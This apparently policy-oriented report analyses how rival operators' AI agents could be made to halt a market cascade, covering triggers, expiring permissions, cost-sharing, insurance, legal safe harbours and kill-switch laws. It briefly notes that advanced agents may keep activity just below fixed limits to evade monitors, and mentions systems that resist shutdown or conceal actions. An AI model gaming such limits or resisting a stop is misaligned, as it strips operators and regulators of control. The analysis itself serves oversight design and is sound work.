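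But suppose the agents count only orders that the supplier has accepted. Each agent then finds itself 2,000 valves short every minute and orders again. After an hour the five agents have ordered 600,000 valves, as many as they would have without the delay. The quoted delivery time is still four weeks, so anyone watching it would think that nothing was wrong. A delay therefore needs a rule that makes waiting orders visible, at least to the agents that placed them.

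### What would the marketplace measure?

Frequency is an ideal trigger for a power grid because every substation can measure it and it means the same thing everywhere. The supplier's quoted delivery time could play a similar role in the valve market. Suppose trading stops for thirty minutes whenever that quote doubles within ten minutes. The mistaken order for 10,000 valves raises the quote from two weeks to four, so the halt begins before any purchasing agent reacts.

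Thirty minutes later, though, the backlog is unchanged, and the agents start ordering as before. The futures pause of 2010 worked because buyers turned up on their own, but in the valve market someone has to find the mistaken order and cancel it. A marketplace could follow Tomašev and colleagues and stay closed until an investigation is complete, but this brings back the magnet effect, because buyers that expect a long closure have a reason to stock up before it.

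A less disruptive measure would be to stop the mistake before it enters the market. Duffy said the Chicago exchange rejects orders at prices far from the current one, so that a typing error can't start a chain of sales. A valve marketplace could likewise hold any order many times larger than a customer's usual one until its operator confirms it. That would have prevented the invented cascade without halting anyone, but it wouldn't catch a cascade of normal-sized orders.

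Most trade between agents has no equivalent of frequency. If the valve buyers spread their purchases evenly over four marketplaces, 10,000 extra valves a minute would show up as 2,500 in each, which might be below every marketplace's limit. The supplier would see all the orders for its valves but has little reason to complain. Reid and colleagues recommend that participants share monitoring data and incident reports so a common system can look for patterns no single firm can see. Until firms supply that data, a trigger can respond only to what one marketplace can measure.

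Another problem is that agents can learn where the limit is. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit, for instance by spacing out a burst of transactions. They recommend hidden limits that change over time, and Reid and colleagues recommend the same for limits on shared resources. Hiding the limit would also make it harder for agents to rush to trade before a halt.

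If the marketplace keeps its rule secret, however, an operator that loses money in a halt can't check whether the marketplace applied the rule correctly or stopped trading to help a favoured member. Operators would then blame the marketplace, and its staff might become reluctant to set a sensitive limit. An independent auditor who could inspect the rule after each halt would reduce this problem. A saboteur could still try to close the market by placing orders until the trigger fired.

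### When the cascade is unfamiliar

People choose limits by looking at past failures, so the limits can become outdated. The US rule for halting trading across the market originally measured falls in points. In October 1997 its first limit was a 350-point fall in the Dow, which was only about 4.5% because share prices had risen so much. When the Dow fell that far, trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, prices fell to the next limit within 25 minutes and trading ended early. The exchanges then switched to percentages.

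A cascade that doesn't affect the measured quantity is harder to deal with than an out-of-date limit, which can be corrected. For example, one supplier's agent might publish a false notice that a safety certificate is no longer necessary, and other agents might copy it into their contracts. Transaction volumes and prices might stay normal for weeks while thousands of uncertified parts change hands, so any trigger based on the speed of trading would miss the problem.

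A manual stop could cover such cases, but operators may come to rely on the trigger. In the running example, a halt costs $1 million, and each of the ten operators loses $10 million if nobody halts, which happens 7.7% of the time. Now suppose a trigger ends 80% of cascades before they do damage, but operators must decide whether to call a halt before they know if the trigger will work.

If nobody calls, each operator's expected loss is now only $2 million. Operators therefore call less often, and the chance that none of them does rises to 46%. The trigger fails in a fifth of those cases, so disaster strikes in 9.3% of cascades, which is more often than with no trigger at all. In general, if a trigger ends a share *r* of cascades and operators still sometimes call, the chance of disaster is

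(1 − *r*)^(−1/(*n*−1)) × (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

which rises with *r*. Once the trigger ends more than 90% of cascades, operators stop calling completely, and their safety depends on the trigger alone. It has to end more than about 92% before disasters become rarer than they were without it.

The result is much better if operators can see that the trigger has failed and still have time to act. They then face the original dilemma in only one cascade in five, and disaster occurs about 1.5% of the time. A marketplace with both kinds of stop should therefore set its trigger to act early and tell every member immediately whether the trigger has acted.

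### When silence means stop

The triggers described so far stop the market when something happens. An alternative is to let trading continue only while a regular message confirms that all is well. If the message does not arrive, everyone stops, much as OpenAI's models stop producing output if its central control tool goes down.

Railways had a version of this rule in the nineteenth century. When a train stopped unexpectedly, its guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail, which the next train set off as it passed. Perez found in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book that a driver who heard the explosion had to stop and could then proceed only with caution. If no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The rule gave him no discretion, so he had no reason to wonder whether other drivers would stop or whether his managers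 would blame him for the delay.

Chemical plants commonly apply the same principle to their safety equipment, which shuts the process down if it loses power or its signal. Perez contrasts these automatic shutdowns with stops that depend on someone understanding an alarm. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure, but staff blamed the pressure on a familiar problem with condensed water. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

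The marketplace could give AI agents a permission to trade that expires after ten seconds unless renewed. If a connection broke or the monitoring system crashed, the agents would then halt instead of trading unsupervised. An agent whose supplier had stopped replying could also tell from the missing renewal that the whole market had halted.

It matters a great deal who sends the message. If all ten operators had to confirm every few seconds that they saw no problem, any of them could close the market by staying silent. This is the one-call rule again, except that an operator could blame its silence on a technical fault. Real faults would also close the market. If each operator's message failed by accident once in 10,000 hours, a market of ten operators would close by mistake about every six weeks, and a market of a hundred about every four days. A single message from the marketplace would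 fail less often, but it would not stop a cascade that the marketplace had not noticed.

Stopping also has to be safer than continuing, and the stop has to last without further help. The freight train that destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 had been parked overnight on a slope, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Perez recounts how firefighters fighting a fire shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer can likewise leave goods released but not paid for. A marketplace that treats silence as a stop signal would therefore need separate rules for new orders, which it can refuse, and for transactions already under way, which it may be safer to finish.

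## Can contracts, insurance or legal protection remove the cost of halting first?

A market with automatic triggers still needs firms that will halt when the triggers miss a cascade, and a firm hesitates because it would lose money that its rivals keep. One remedy is to repay the firm. To use invented figures, ten operators that stand to lose $100 million between them can easily afford the $1 million that a halt costs one of them. In theory the right repayment removes every reason to wait, but in practice the cost combines lost trade, damages for breach and blame, and no single tool covers all three. The evidence comes from a questionnaire experiment, shipping, factories and refineries, but for AI agents there are only proposals.

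### Sharing the bill

Suppose one of *n* operators halts the cascade at a cost of *c*, and each of the others then pays it *c*/*n*. The halter receives

(*n* − 1) × *c*/*n* = *c*(*n* − 1)/*n*

and is left with a cost of

*c* − *c*(*n* − 1)/*n* = *c*/*n*

which is exactly what everyone else pays. In the running example, each of the nine others pays $100,000, and the halter keeps a cost of $100,000. An operator that waits for a rival to act will pay $100,000 anyway, and it loses another $10,000 for every second it waits. It does best to halt as soon as it is sure there is a cascade.

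All ten operators have good reason to sign such an agreement in advance, because it reduces each one's loss per cascade from an expected $1 million to $100,000 plus whatever damage occurs before somebody notices. The expected loss without an agreement is $1 million whether the operators choose once or can reconsider every second.

The agreement works fully only if the marketplace acts on the first call and the others add no cost. If several operators call at once and each incurs a separate $1 million, every extra call costs all ten operators another $100,000 each. Each operator then has a slight reason to leave the call to someone else, and in a one-off decision the chance that nobody halts is 0.6%, compared with 7.7% without sharing.

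Making the silent operators pay also matters. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a weaker scheme in which only the volunteers split the cost. At the costs used here, ten operators would then fail to halt a cascade about 2% of the time, because an operator that stays silent still pays nothing when another calls the halt. They note that rational players would prefer to commit beforehand to a scheme in which everyone shares the cost.

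A questionnaire sent to students in Bern tested the weaker scheme and drew 465 usable responses. Each student belonged to a group of two, four or eight and could earn 100 points if anyone in the group volunteered. Volunteering cost 40 or 80 points.

| Group size | Volunteered at 40 points, full cost | Volunteered at 40 points, shared | Volunteered at 80 points, full cost | Volunteered at 80 points, shared |
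|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 66% | 21% | 53% |
| 4 | 24% | 41% | 18% | 25% |
| 8 | 24% | 22% | 15% | 29% |

Overall, sharing roughly doubled the odds that a student would volunteer. Each percentage is based on only 33 to 45 people, so chance may explain why sharing showed no effect in groups of eight at the lower cost. The students had no time pressure and no lawyers to consult, and the experiment did not include a scheme in which everyone pays.

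Equal shares suit operators with equal stakes. Suppose instead that one firm has $55 million at risk and the other nine have $5 million each. If each pays $100,000 for a halt, the large firm will want one when the chance of a cascade exceeds 0.2%, and the small firms only when it exceeds 2%. Shares in proportion to the amount at risk remove the disagreement. If operator *i* has *b*ᵢ at risk out of a total of *B*, it pays *c* × *b*ᵢ/*B*, and it gains from a halt when the probability *p* of a cascade satisfies

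*p* × *b*ᵢ > *c* × *b*ᵢ/*B*, or *p* > *c*/*B*

Its own stake cancels out, so all ten want to halt at the same point, here 1%.

### How shipowners share a sacrifice

Shipping has long divided losses in this way. When a ship is in danger, its crew may throw some cargo overboard to save the rest. Under a custom called *general average*, everyone whose property survives helps pay for what was lost. Shipping contracts commonly adopt the terms set out in the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* (2016).

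Suppose the crew sacrifices cargo worth $1 million, and the ship and remaining cargo are worth $9 million when the voyage ends. The rules add the lost $1 million back before dividing the loss, so every owner, including the owner of the sacrificed cargo, contributes 10% of the value of their property. That owner recovers $900,000 and bears $100,000, the same division as in the running example.

The rules also separate payment from fault. An owner can claim the contribution it is owed even if another party's mistake caused the danger, and the others can still pursue that party later. A marketplace could likewise repay the operator that halted before anyone knows whose agent started the cascade. The rules even cover something like exit, because if vessels under tow are in common danger and one disconnects, the disconnection counts as a shared sacrifice even if it was meant to save only that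 vessel.

Other parts of the rules are less encouraging for AI operators. They exclude loss of market and any loss caused by delay, which may be most of a trading firm's losses from a halt. The claimant must prove its loss and has up to 12 months to supply the details. The danger may also have to be real. In *Joseph Watson v Firemen's Fund* (1922), an English court refused to make the parties share the loss after a captain damaged cargo by using steam to put out a fire that did not exist.

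A ship's captain has the authority to order the sacrifice, so the cargo owners never have to wait for one another. General average therefore doesn't show that compensating people for sacrifices makes them act sooner either.

### Six tools and three costs

Suppose the $1 million consists of $500,000 in damages for late deliveries, $300,000 in lost trade, and $200,000 in lost goodwill and management time from being blamed. The halter owes $400,000 of the damages to other members of the marketplace and $100,000 to outsiders.

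| Tool | Damages for breach | Lost trade | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Removes those owed to members | No effect | Little effect |
| Safe harbour in law | Can also remove those owed to outsiders | No effect | Fewer lawsuits, same reputation |
| Insurance or common fund | Repays them | Repays what the firm can prove | No effect |
| Named duty-holder or rota | No effect | No effect, but firms take turns | Removes much of it |
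| Sealed calls | No effect | No effect | Hides who called |
| Penalty for halting late | No effect | No effect | Makes silence costly too |

In a slow cascade, the average wait before the first operator halts is proportional to the cost that operator bears alone. Without contracts, insurance or legal protection, the wait is 90 seconds. It falls by nine seconds for each $100,000 of the cost that these measures remove or share with others.

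### When halting is not a breach

The simplest tool is a clause in the marketplace's terms under which a member who halts in good faith does not breach its contracts with other members, and deadlines move back by the length of the pause. This removes $400,000 of the cost of halting first and cuts the average wait to 54 seconds. The loss shifts to other members, such as a pump maker whose valves arrive late. Members may accept this if each expects to cause such delays at some times and suffer them at others.

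Firms would have to write their own clause on what they owe each other when a system must stop. Perez points out that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on matters such as technical access, but does not cover these obligations.

A contract cannot bind a customer who never signed it, so protection against claims by outsiders needs legislation. A statutory safe harbour, like the one that investigators of the 2003 blackout wanted for grid operators, would remove the other $100,000 and cut the wait to 45 seconds if firms trusted it.

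American workplace law shows why such protections might not remove the cost of halting first. In June 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. Less than two weeks later, a foreman told two other workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on a section of the old screen. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

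In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall, Secretary of Labor* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a regulation protecting workers who refuse dangerous tasks. A worker may refuse if a reasonable person in the same position would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to use the normal channels. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to fix the problem.

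This protection has large gaps. The two men waited more than five and a half years to learn that the regulation was valid, and the court left open whether the company owed them the six hours' pay. A worker can still lose his job if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith. The regulation also gives workers no power to clear others from a dangerous place, so it lets them leave but does not provide a shared stop. The case includes no figures on how many workers use the right or how many injuries it prevents.

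A firm that halts its agents would face the same uncertainty about good faith. If its lawyers think there is a 30% chance that a court will reject the defence, its expected damages are still $150,000, and the average wait rises again from 45 seconds to 59. Records of what the firm could see at the time would help, because good faith is judged on that information. Placing the burden of proof on whoever challenges the halt would also help. The marketplace could also list signs that always justify a halt, such as a delivery quote that doubles within ten minutes. Firms would then be nearly certain of protection in familiar cascades, but the legal risk would remain in new ones.

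### Who would insure a halt?

A contract clause or legal safe harbour does not compensate the first operator to halt for lost trade, but an insurer or a common fund could. If the ten operators shared the $300,000 in lost trade equally, only the $200,000 cost of being blamed would still give each of them a reason to wait for another to halt first. The average wait would fall to 18 seconds.

An insurer that already covers the ten firms against cascades has a strong reason to pay for halts, because a halt costs $1 million and a claim could cost it $100 million. Marine policies commonly apply this principle through a "sue and labour" clause, under which the insurer repays what the owner reasonably spends to prevent an insured loss.

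The closest proposal for AI agents is the Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026 by researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its three parts. An escrow account holds the agent's fee until someone verifies that the job is done, the operator posts collateral before its agent can handle a customer's money, and an underwriter can promise to repay the customer if the agent fails. All three protect the customer. An agent that halted halfway through a job would not have completed it, so its operator could lose the fee unless the standard made an exception for halting. The escrow accounts could also hold money to repay operators that halt, but the standard would need a new rule for this.

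Measuring the loss is harder than collecting the money, because nobody can observe the orders a sales agent would have taken during the half hour it was stopped. If the firm can prove only half of its $300,000 loss, the average wait rises from 18 seconds to 32. If it can exaggerate the loss, it can profit from halting. Under the 90% rule, a firm that claims $1.5 million for a total cost of $1 million receives $1.35 million from the others and makes $350,000 by closing the market.

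A fixed payment avoids arguments about proof, but it overpays any firm with little to lose. False alarms would also cost the fund far more than cascades would. Ten nervous operators would produce one false alarm every ten days, as calculated earlier, and repaying $900,000 each time would cost more than $30 million a year.

### Naming who must halt

Blame is the hardest consequence of halting to compensate for, but a firm that closes the market during its assigned week on duty is likely to have less to explain than one that interferes uninvited. Assigning the duty also stops firms from waiting for each other to act, provided the others really do stay silent, because the firm on duty would then rather pay $1 million than lose $10 million.

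California applied this idea to its oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The state's rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, divides the authority to stop work. Any worker, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious harm, and may recommend shutting down a unit. Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown. The employer must document every recommendation and shutdown, and must answer written hazard reports, including anonymous ones, within 30 days.

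The written record is worth copying. If every operator's agent could send the duty-holder a recorded recommendation to stop, a duty-holder that ignored five such recommendations would have as much to explain as one that raised a false alarm.

No one has measured how well this works on its own. In its *Notice of Proposed Action*, issued for a hearing in January 2026, California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board reports that safety performance has improved significantly under the refinery rule as a whole, but that disruptions causing fires, injuries or excess emissions remain unusually frequent. The rule also introduced hazard analyses, safety audits and many other measures, so the board's assessment can't show how much the authority to stop contributed.

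Rival firms could take turns halting first. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) proves that players who interact repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain any efficient arrangement by threatening to end cooperation after a breach. The threat is weak if cascades are rare. If one occurs every five years and ten firms are on the rota, a firm that halts at its own expense might wait 50 years for its next turn. A rota therefore works better combined with cost sharing than as a substitute for it.

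The marketplace could instead give the duty to the lowest bidder. Firms would then estimate their own losses, so no adjuster would have to. Payment is hard to structure, though, because a fee for every halt rewards false alarms, while a fixed annual fee leaves the duty-holder to pay for each halt itself.

A single duty-holder can also miss the cascade. If it misses one in five, adding an equally reliable deputy reduces the share missed to 4% when their errors are independent, but only to about 15% when both rely on the same language model and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. The duty-holder may also start waiting for its deputy to act, unless the marketplace charges it for any halt the deputy has to make.

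### Secret calls and fines for silence

A sealed call goes to a neutral party, which keeps it secret until enough operators have called. Combined with cost-sharing, this removes most of the fear of calling under a threshold rule. Calling costs an operator nothing unless the stop takes effect, and then the stop costs the operator $100,000 whether or not it called.

Acting together may also protect firms that call a halt, since closing a market can look prudent when five firms do it but reckless when only one does. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a cost of volunteering that falls exponentially as more people volunteer. If that cost starts low enough, larger groups can become more likely to succeed, the reverse of the usual result.

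Secrecy is hard to combine with the other tools. A firm that wants the fund to repay its lost trade has to tell the fund what it did, and a court might order the neutral party to open its records. The stop also can't begin until the last required call arrives. If each of ten operators takes ten minutes on average to notice a cascade, the third notices 142 seconds after the first, and that delay costs the group about $14 million.

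Another option is to penalize operators for halting late. Suppose each operator that failed to call a halt pays a fine of $10,000 for every second the cascade runs. This doubles the cost of waiting, so the average wait halves from 90 seconds to 45. If the fines go into the common fund, the group as a whole loses no money to them.

Fines are hard to target because a firm that saw the cascade and waited may look the same as one that saw nothing. Fining only firms whose logs contain an alarm gives every firm a reason to buy a worse alarm, but fining every firm punishes those that really saw nothing. Fines also encourage firms to halt on weaker evidence. If each operator owes a further $10 million when nobody stops a cascade, a lone operator should halt when the chance of a cascade reaches 5%, instead of 10%.

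### The price of a cheap stop

Each of these tools lowers the deciding firm's cost of halting or raises its cost of waiting, but most don't change what a halt costs its rivals. If a pause costs each of nine rivals $2 million, a firm that pays only $100,000 can do them $18 million of harm by closing the market on their busiest afternoon.

Legislators worried about similar abuse when they wrote the workplace safety law behind the Whirlpool case. Congress rejected a proposal to keep paying workers who stayed away from certain toxic substances, and another to let officials temporarily close a dangerous plant. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes the sponsor of one version of the bill, who conceded there was "no documentation" for the fear that inspectors would misuse the power to close plants, but dropped that power anyway because the fear was so common.

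Perez cites the British rail operator Greater Anglia, which counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, even though misuse is an offence. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Firms are easier to identify than passengers and have more to lose, so a marketplace could raise a member's share after each unjustified stop. If the share started at $100,000 and doubled each time, the fourth unjustified stop in a year would cost the firm $800,000.

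In Toyota's car factories, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, which summons a team leader but does not stop the assembly line at once. The line stops only if the two of them haven't solved the problem and cleared the alarm by the time the car reaches the end of that work area, and it then stops without a further decision. Pulling the cord therefore causes little disruption for anyone.

In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a failed GM factory in Fremont, California, largely with its former workers, and gave them the cord. Quality soon improved greatly, but the workers also got new training, a team system and greater job security, so the cord's effect is hard to isolate. Unlike rival operators, Toyota bore the whole cost of a stopped line and kept the whole benefit.

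A marketplace could copy the delay. An operator's call would alert a reviewer, and trading would stop after 30 seconds unless the reviewer cancelled the call. This would screen out obvious mistakes but cost the group $3 million in every real cascade.

### Paying people does not make them faster

In the slow cascade, a contract clause, a safe harbour and a common fund together could reduce the average strategic wait from 90 seconds to 18. The larger delay would then be the 35 seconds that OpenAI's control room may need to carry out a halt, which payments cannot shorten.

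Money helps even less in faster cascades. Without cost-sharing, a 35-second halt stops being worthwhile once each operator is losing about $257,000 a second. Full cost-sharing raises that threshold to about $283,000, and making the halt free raises it to $286,000. Above that rate, each operator loses its entire $10 million before the halt takes effect.

Practice in using a stop signal may reduce delays more than payment for halting would. After Steven McCluskey's fatal accident on the escalator at Davis station, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to press the stop buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone used the stop within about two minutes. This is one incident, and news of the death may have taught riders as much as the campaign did. But pressing the button had never cost anyone anything, so a lower cost cannot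 explain the improvement.

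## Who could make rival firms accept a common stop?

Cost-sharing, safe harbours and automatic triggers work only if the operators have already accepted common rules. Getting them to accept the rules is also a collective-action problem, because a firm that stays outside can benefit from the others' halts while it keeps trading. Stock exchanges have solved this problem twice, under pressure from regulators, and a coalition of computer security experts partly solved it with no power to compel anyone. For AI agents, there are some proposals but only a few laws, and none of those laws was written for cascades between firms. The dollar figures in this section are again invented.

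### Three firms join and seven stay out

Suppose ten operators can choose between two marketplaces, only one of which has a shared stop. A cascade happens every five years and costs each operator $10 million, or $2 million a year on average. The stop interrupts trade fairly often, mostly because of false alarms, which costs each operator on that marketplace $500,000 a year. Cascades spread across both marketplaces, and each operator that accepts the stop removes a tenth of the damage for all ten.

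A firm that accepts the stop alone pays $500,000 a year and saves $200,000. If *k* firms accept it, each of them gains *k* × $200,000 − $500,000 a year, while every other firm gains *k* × $200,000 and pays nothing.

| Firms that accept the stop | Yearly gain to each of them | Yearly gain to each firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$300,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | −$100,000 | $400,000 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
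| 4 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| 9 | $1.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 10 | $1.5 million | No firm is outside |

Three firms is the smallest group that profits from the stop, and membership is likely to stay at three. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then abandon the stop. But a fourth firm would gain only $300,000 a year as a member, compared with the $600,000 it already gains as an outsider. Seven firms therefore trade on the marketplace that never halts, and cascades still do 70% of the damage they would do without a stop.

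One remedy is an agreement that takes effect only when all ten firms have signed. A firm that refuses then gives up $1.5 million a year, so it should sign. But once nine firms have signed, they would each gain $1.3 million by going ahead without the tenth. If the tenth expects this, it will refuse to sign so that it gains $1.8 million. Someone other than the signatories therefore has to enforce the rule that all ten must sign.

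The problem disappears if cascades cannot cross between marketplaces. Firms that accept the stop then keep all of its benefit, and a marketplace without a stop loses customers. The New York Stock Exchange could advertise its slowdowns to investors partly because orders that stayed there got better prices. In the valve market, however, separate marketplaces would not contain a cascade, because the pump makers on both would be reacting to the same supplier's backlog.

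### Signing before anyone knows who will halt

Firms have the best reason to agree while none of them knows who will have to halt first. In the earlier example, each of ten similar operators expects to lose $1 million in a cascade, or about $100,000 if they all share the cost of a prompt halt, so all ten should want to sign.

Now suppose that after several cascades everyone has noticed that the firm with the best monitoring always halts at once. The other nine pay nothing, and an agreement to share the cost would make each of them pay $100,000 each time. The firm that halts would save $900,000, but it would need all of that to compensate the nine for signing. The agreement no longer produces a net gain for the group, because the firm now halts promptly without it.

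Acting early is also difficult because firms may not believe in the danger before the first cascade. If they expect a cascade every fifty years instead of every five, a stop that all ten accept saves each firm $200,000 a year and still costs $500,000. Some firms also know from the start whether a cascade will help or hurt them. A supplier whose orders grow during a cascade has little reason to sign at any time.

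The best time to seek agreement may therefore be just after a first serious failure, when nobody doubts the danger and any firm could still be the next to halt. Both agreements in finance were made at such a time.

### A year in 1988, two weeks in 2010

On 20 October 1987, the day after the crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in share-index futures for most of an hour. Many large shares had stopped trading in New York, and there were rumours that the New York Stock Exchange would close, so Chicago risked being the only place left to sell.

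A presidential task force concluded in January 1988 that shares, options and futures were in effect one market and needed coordinated trading halts. The exchanges in New York and Chicago then drew up a joint plan. The separate regulators for shares and futures had both approved matching rules by October, a year after the 1987 crash.

The exchanges moved much faster after the flash crash of Thursday 6 May 2010. That day, officials from all the share markets settled on a single standard for cancelling trades at absurd prices. The following Monday, Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and of FINRA, the body that supervises brokers. By her account, they agreed that such price swings were unacceptable. Less than two weeks after the crash, the exchanges and FINRA filed identical rules for pausing trading in individual shares for five minutes.

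Several things made this easier than it would be for operators of AI agents. The people who had to agree could fit in one room. They all answered to one regulator, which had to approve any new rule and was already investigating whether the exchanges' differing practices had made the crash worse. The pause would apply to every exchange at once, so none could win orders by staying open. The exchanges also proposed it as a trial that would end on 10 December and at first cover only shares in the S&P 500, so an exchange with doubts was not making a permanent commitment.

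In both episodes, a visible disaster had already happened and a regulator was waiting for an answer, so neither shows that rivals will agree on a stop by themselves. The exchanges may have signed partly because they expected someone else to write the rule if they didn't.

### A coalition that could compel nobody

The effort to stop the Conficker worm tested how far rivals could cooperate without a regulator. From November 2008 the worm infected millions of computers, which then tried to fetch instructions from websites. Each day it generated a new list of 250 possible web addresses, and its author could take control by registering just one. The defenders worked out the lists in advance and tried to register or block every address first.

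At first, a small firm called Support Intelligence paid for much of this itself, registering about 500 addresses a day, according to Piscitello's (2010) *Conficker Summary and Review*. In January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system. Microsoft and several other companies contributed money, but Neustar, which ran the .biz addresses, still considered the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable" because so much of the burden fell on one person. At a meeting in Atlanta that February, the operators of .com, .org and three other groups of addresses volunteered to block the names themselves. Much as the theory describes, the volunteer bore the cost of halting first until others were persuaded to share it.

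The worm's author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 national and other registries. The group had less than three weeks to recruit those registries. Most cooperated, but Piscitello reports that some national ones refused to block anything without a court order.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US government, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group. All but one thought it had succeeded, at least partly, in keeping the Conficker worm's author from using the infected computers for a major attack. Many companies had serious worries about helping their competitors when they joined, but they largely overcame those worries. In March 2009 the group failed to register three addresses, which allowed the worm's author to update infected machines. At least five million computers were still infected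 at the time of the review. Nobody could make the owners clean them, and members described the cleanup effort as an "absolute failure".

These are the members' own judgements, and their task was easier than halting trade. Blocking an address that only a criminal wanted cost a registry very little once ICANN had waived its fees, whereas an operator that halts loses orders. The group also had months to organise. Its experience is therefore some evidence that rivals can cooperate, but much weaker evidence that they can do so within minutes while each is losing business.

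### Five candidates for the job

Someone with power over many operators could impose a stop without waiting for them to agree. The candidates differ in which operators they can reach and what they would lose by acting. None of them has yet halted a cascade among agents, so the comparison relies mostly on reasoning from their positions.

| Who could impose the stop | Whom it reaches | Why it might delay |
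|---|---|---|
| A marketplace | Everyone who trades through it | It loses fees during a halt, and members may move to a rival that halts less |
| A payment network | Everyone who pays through it, on any marketplace | It loses fees and blocks many harmless purchases |
| A model provider | Every agent that runs on its model | It loses revenue, and its customers can switch to another model |
| A protocol's stewards | Developers who choose to adopt the standard | They depend on support from companies that the stop would affect |
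| A regulator | Every firm within its jurisdiction | It fears blame for a false alarm and may lack evidence |

The marketplace is the natural place for a stop because it can see the orders and refuse them. But it is also the candidate most exposed to competition, as the example of the ten operators showed.

A payment network is harder to leave, because a seller that drops it loses customers. But it can block only payments, so if the pump makers pay for valves 30 days after delivery, it would not stop any orders during the cascade. Breeden warns that AI companies and payment systems are each developing their own protocols and could divide the market into separate closed systems. Each network could then halt only the agents inside its own system.

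Model providers can act quickly but bluntly. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 on the US government's orders, customers everywhere waited until 1 July for full access to the public one, although Perez notes that the company considered the underlying fault narrow and already known. Businesses are preparing for the next withdrawal. *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, from the consultancy Gartner, urges large companies to build systems that can switch models if a provider goes offline. That is sensible for each company, but if the agents in a cascade switch models automatically, a provider that halts its own model would send them to a competitor and lose the revenue without stopping the cascade.

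The organizations that maintain a protocol don't control the systems running it. The Agentic AI Foundation could define a stop message for A2A, but the software that would have to act on it runs on other people's computers. The foundation could help by making a stop easy to adopt and the same everywhere.

A regulator loses no trade by ordering a halt, and it can bind every marketplace in its territory, so firms there can't gain by halting less than their rivals. It can't bind firms abroad unless other countries cooperate, though some foreign exchanges have linked their halts to the American ones. However, a regulator is poorly placed to notice a cascade in its first ten minutes. In finance, the SEC approves the halt rule in advance and the exchanges run it, so no official has to decide anything while prices are falling.

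Whoever enforces a common stop must also know which firm operates each agent. A September 2026 workshop memo, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, proposes standard identifiers for agents and automated containment that works at the speed of AI systems, but it is not binding.

### What the law requires so far

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop or be able to stop. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only three of the seven concern stopping a system while it runs, and the others concern suspending a service or withdrawing a licence. No instrument in the survey provides for halting at several points at once or specifies who may allow a restart.

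The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI. For example, an AI agent trading shares in New York is still subject to the exchange's circuit breakers, but nothing equivalent applies to an agent buying valves.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or similar means of halting it in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), a firm with reason to think that such a system poses a risk must stop using it for the time being, and must tell the authorities and the company that provided or distributed it. No public authority may press the button. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days.

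Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed the timetable. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Annex III covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so even then the rules would not apply to most purchasing agents.

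Korea and Vietnam go further on paper. The head of any central government agency in Korea can require an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so a purely financial cascade would not qualify. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets the competent state agencies require that a system be temporarily suspended after a serious incident. Perez considers this the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping, although it deals with one system at a time.

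The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI systems suspended or shut down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu argues that in its order against Anthropic, the government improvised with a trade rule that left it no option between doing nothing and forcing a worldwide shutdown. The bill is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

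The bill would do little about a cascade like those described here because it would mainly cover model providers, not pump makers. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used computing power worth more than $100 million to develop it.

The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. If ten operators lose $10 million each, their combined losses reach that threshold only when they have nothing left to save. The other kinds involve a system that resists shutdown, conceals what it is doing or pursues a goal nobody intended, and the purchasing agents in the valve market did none of these.

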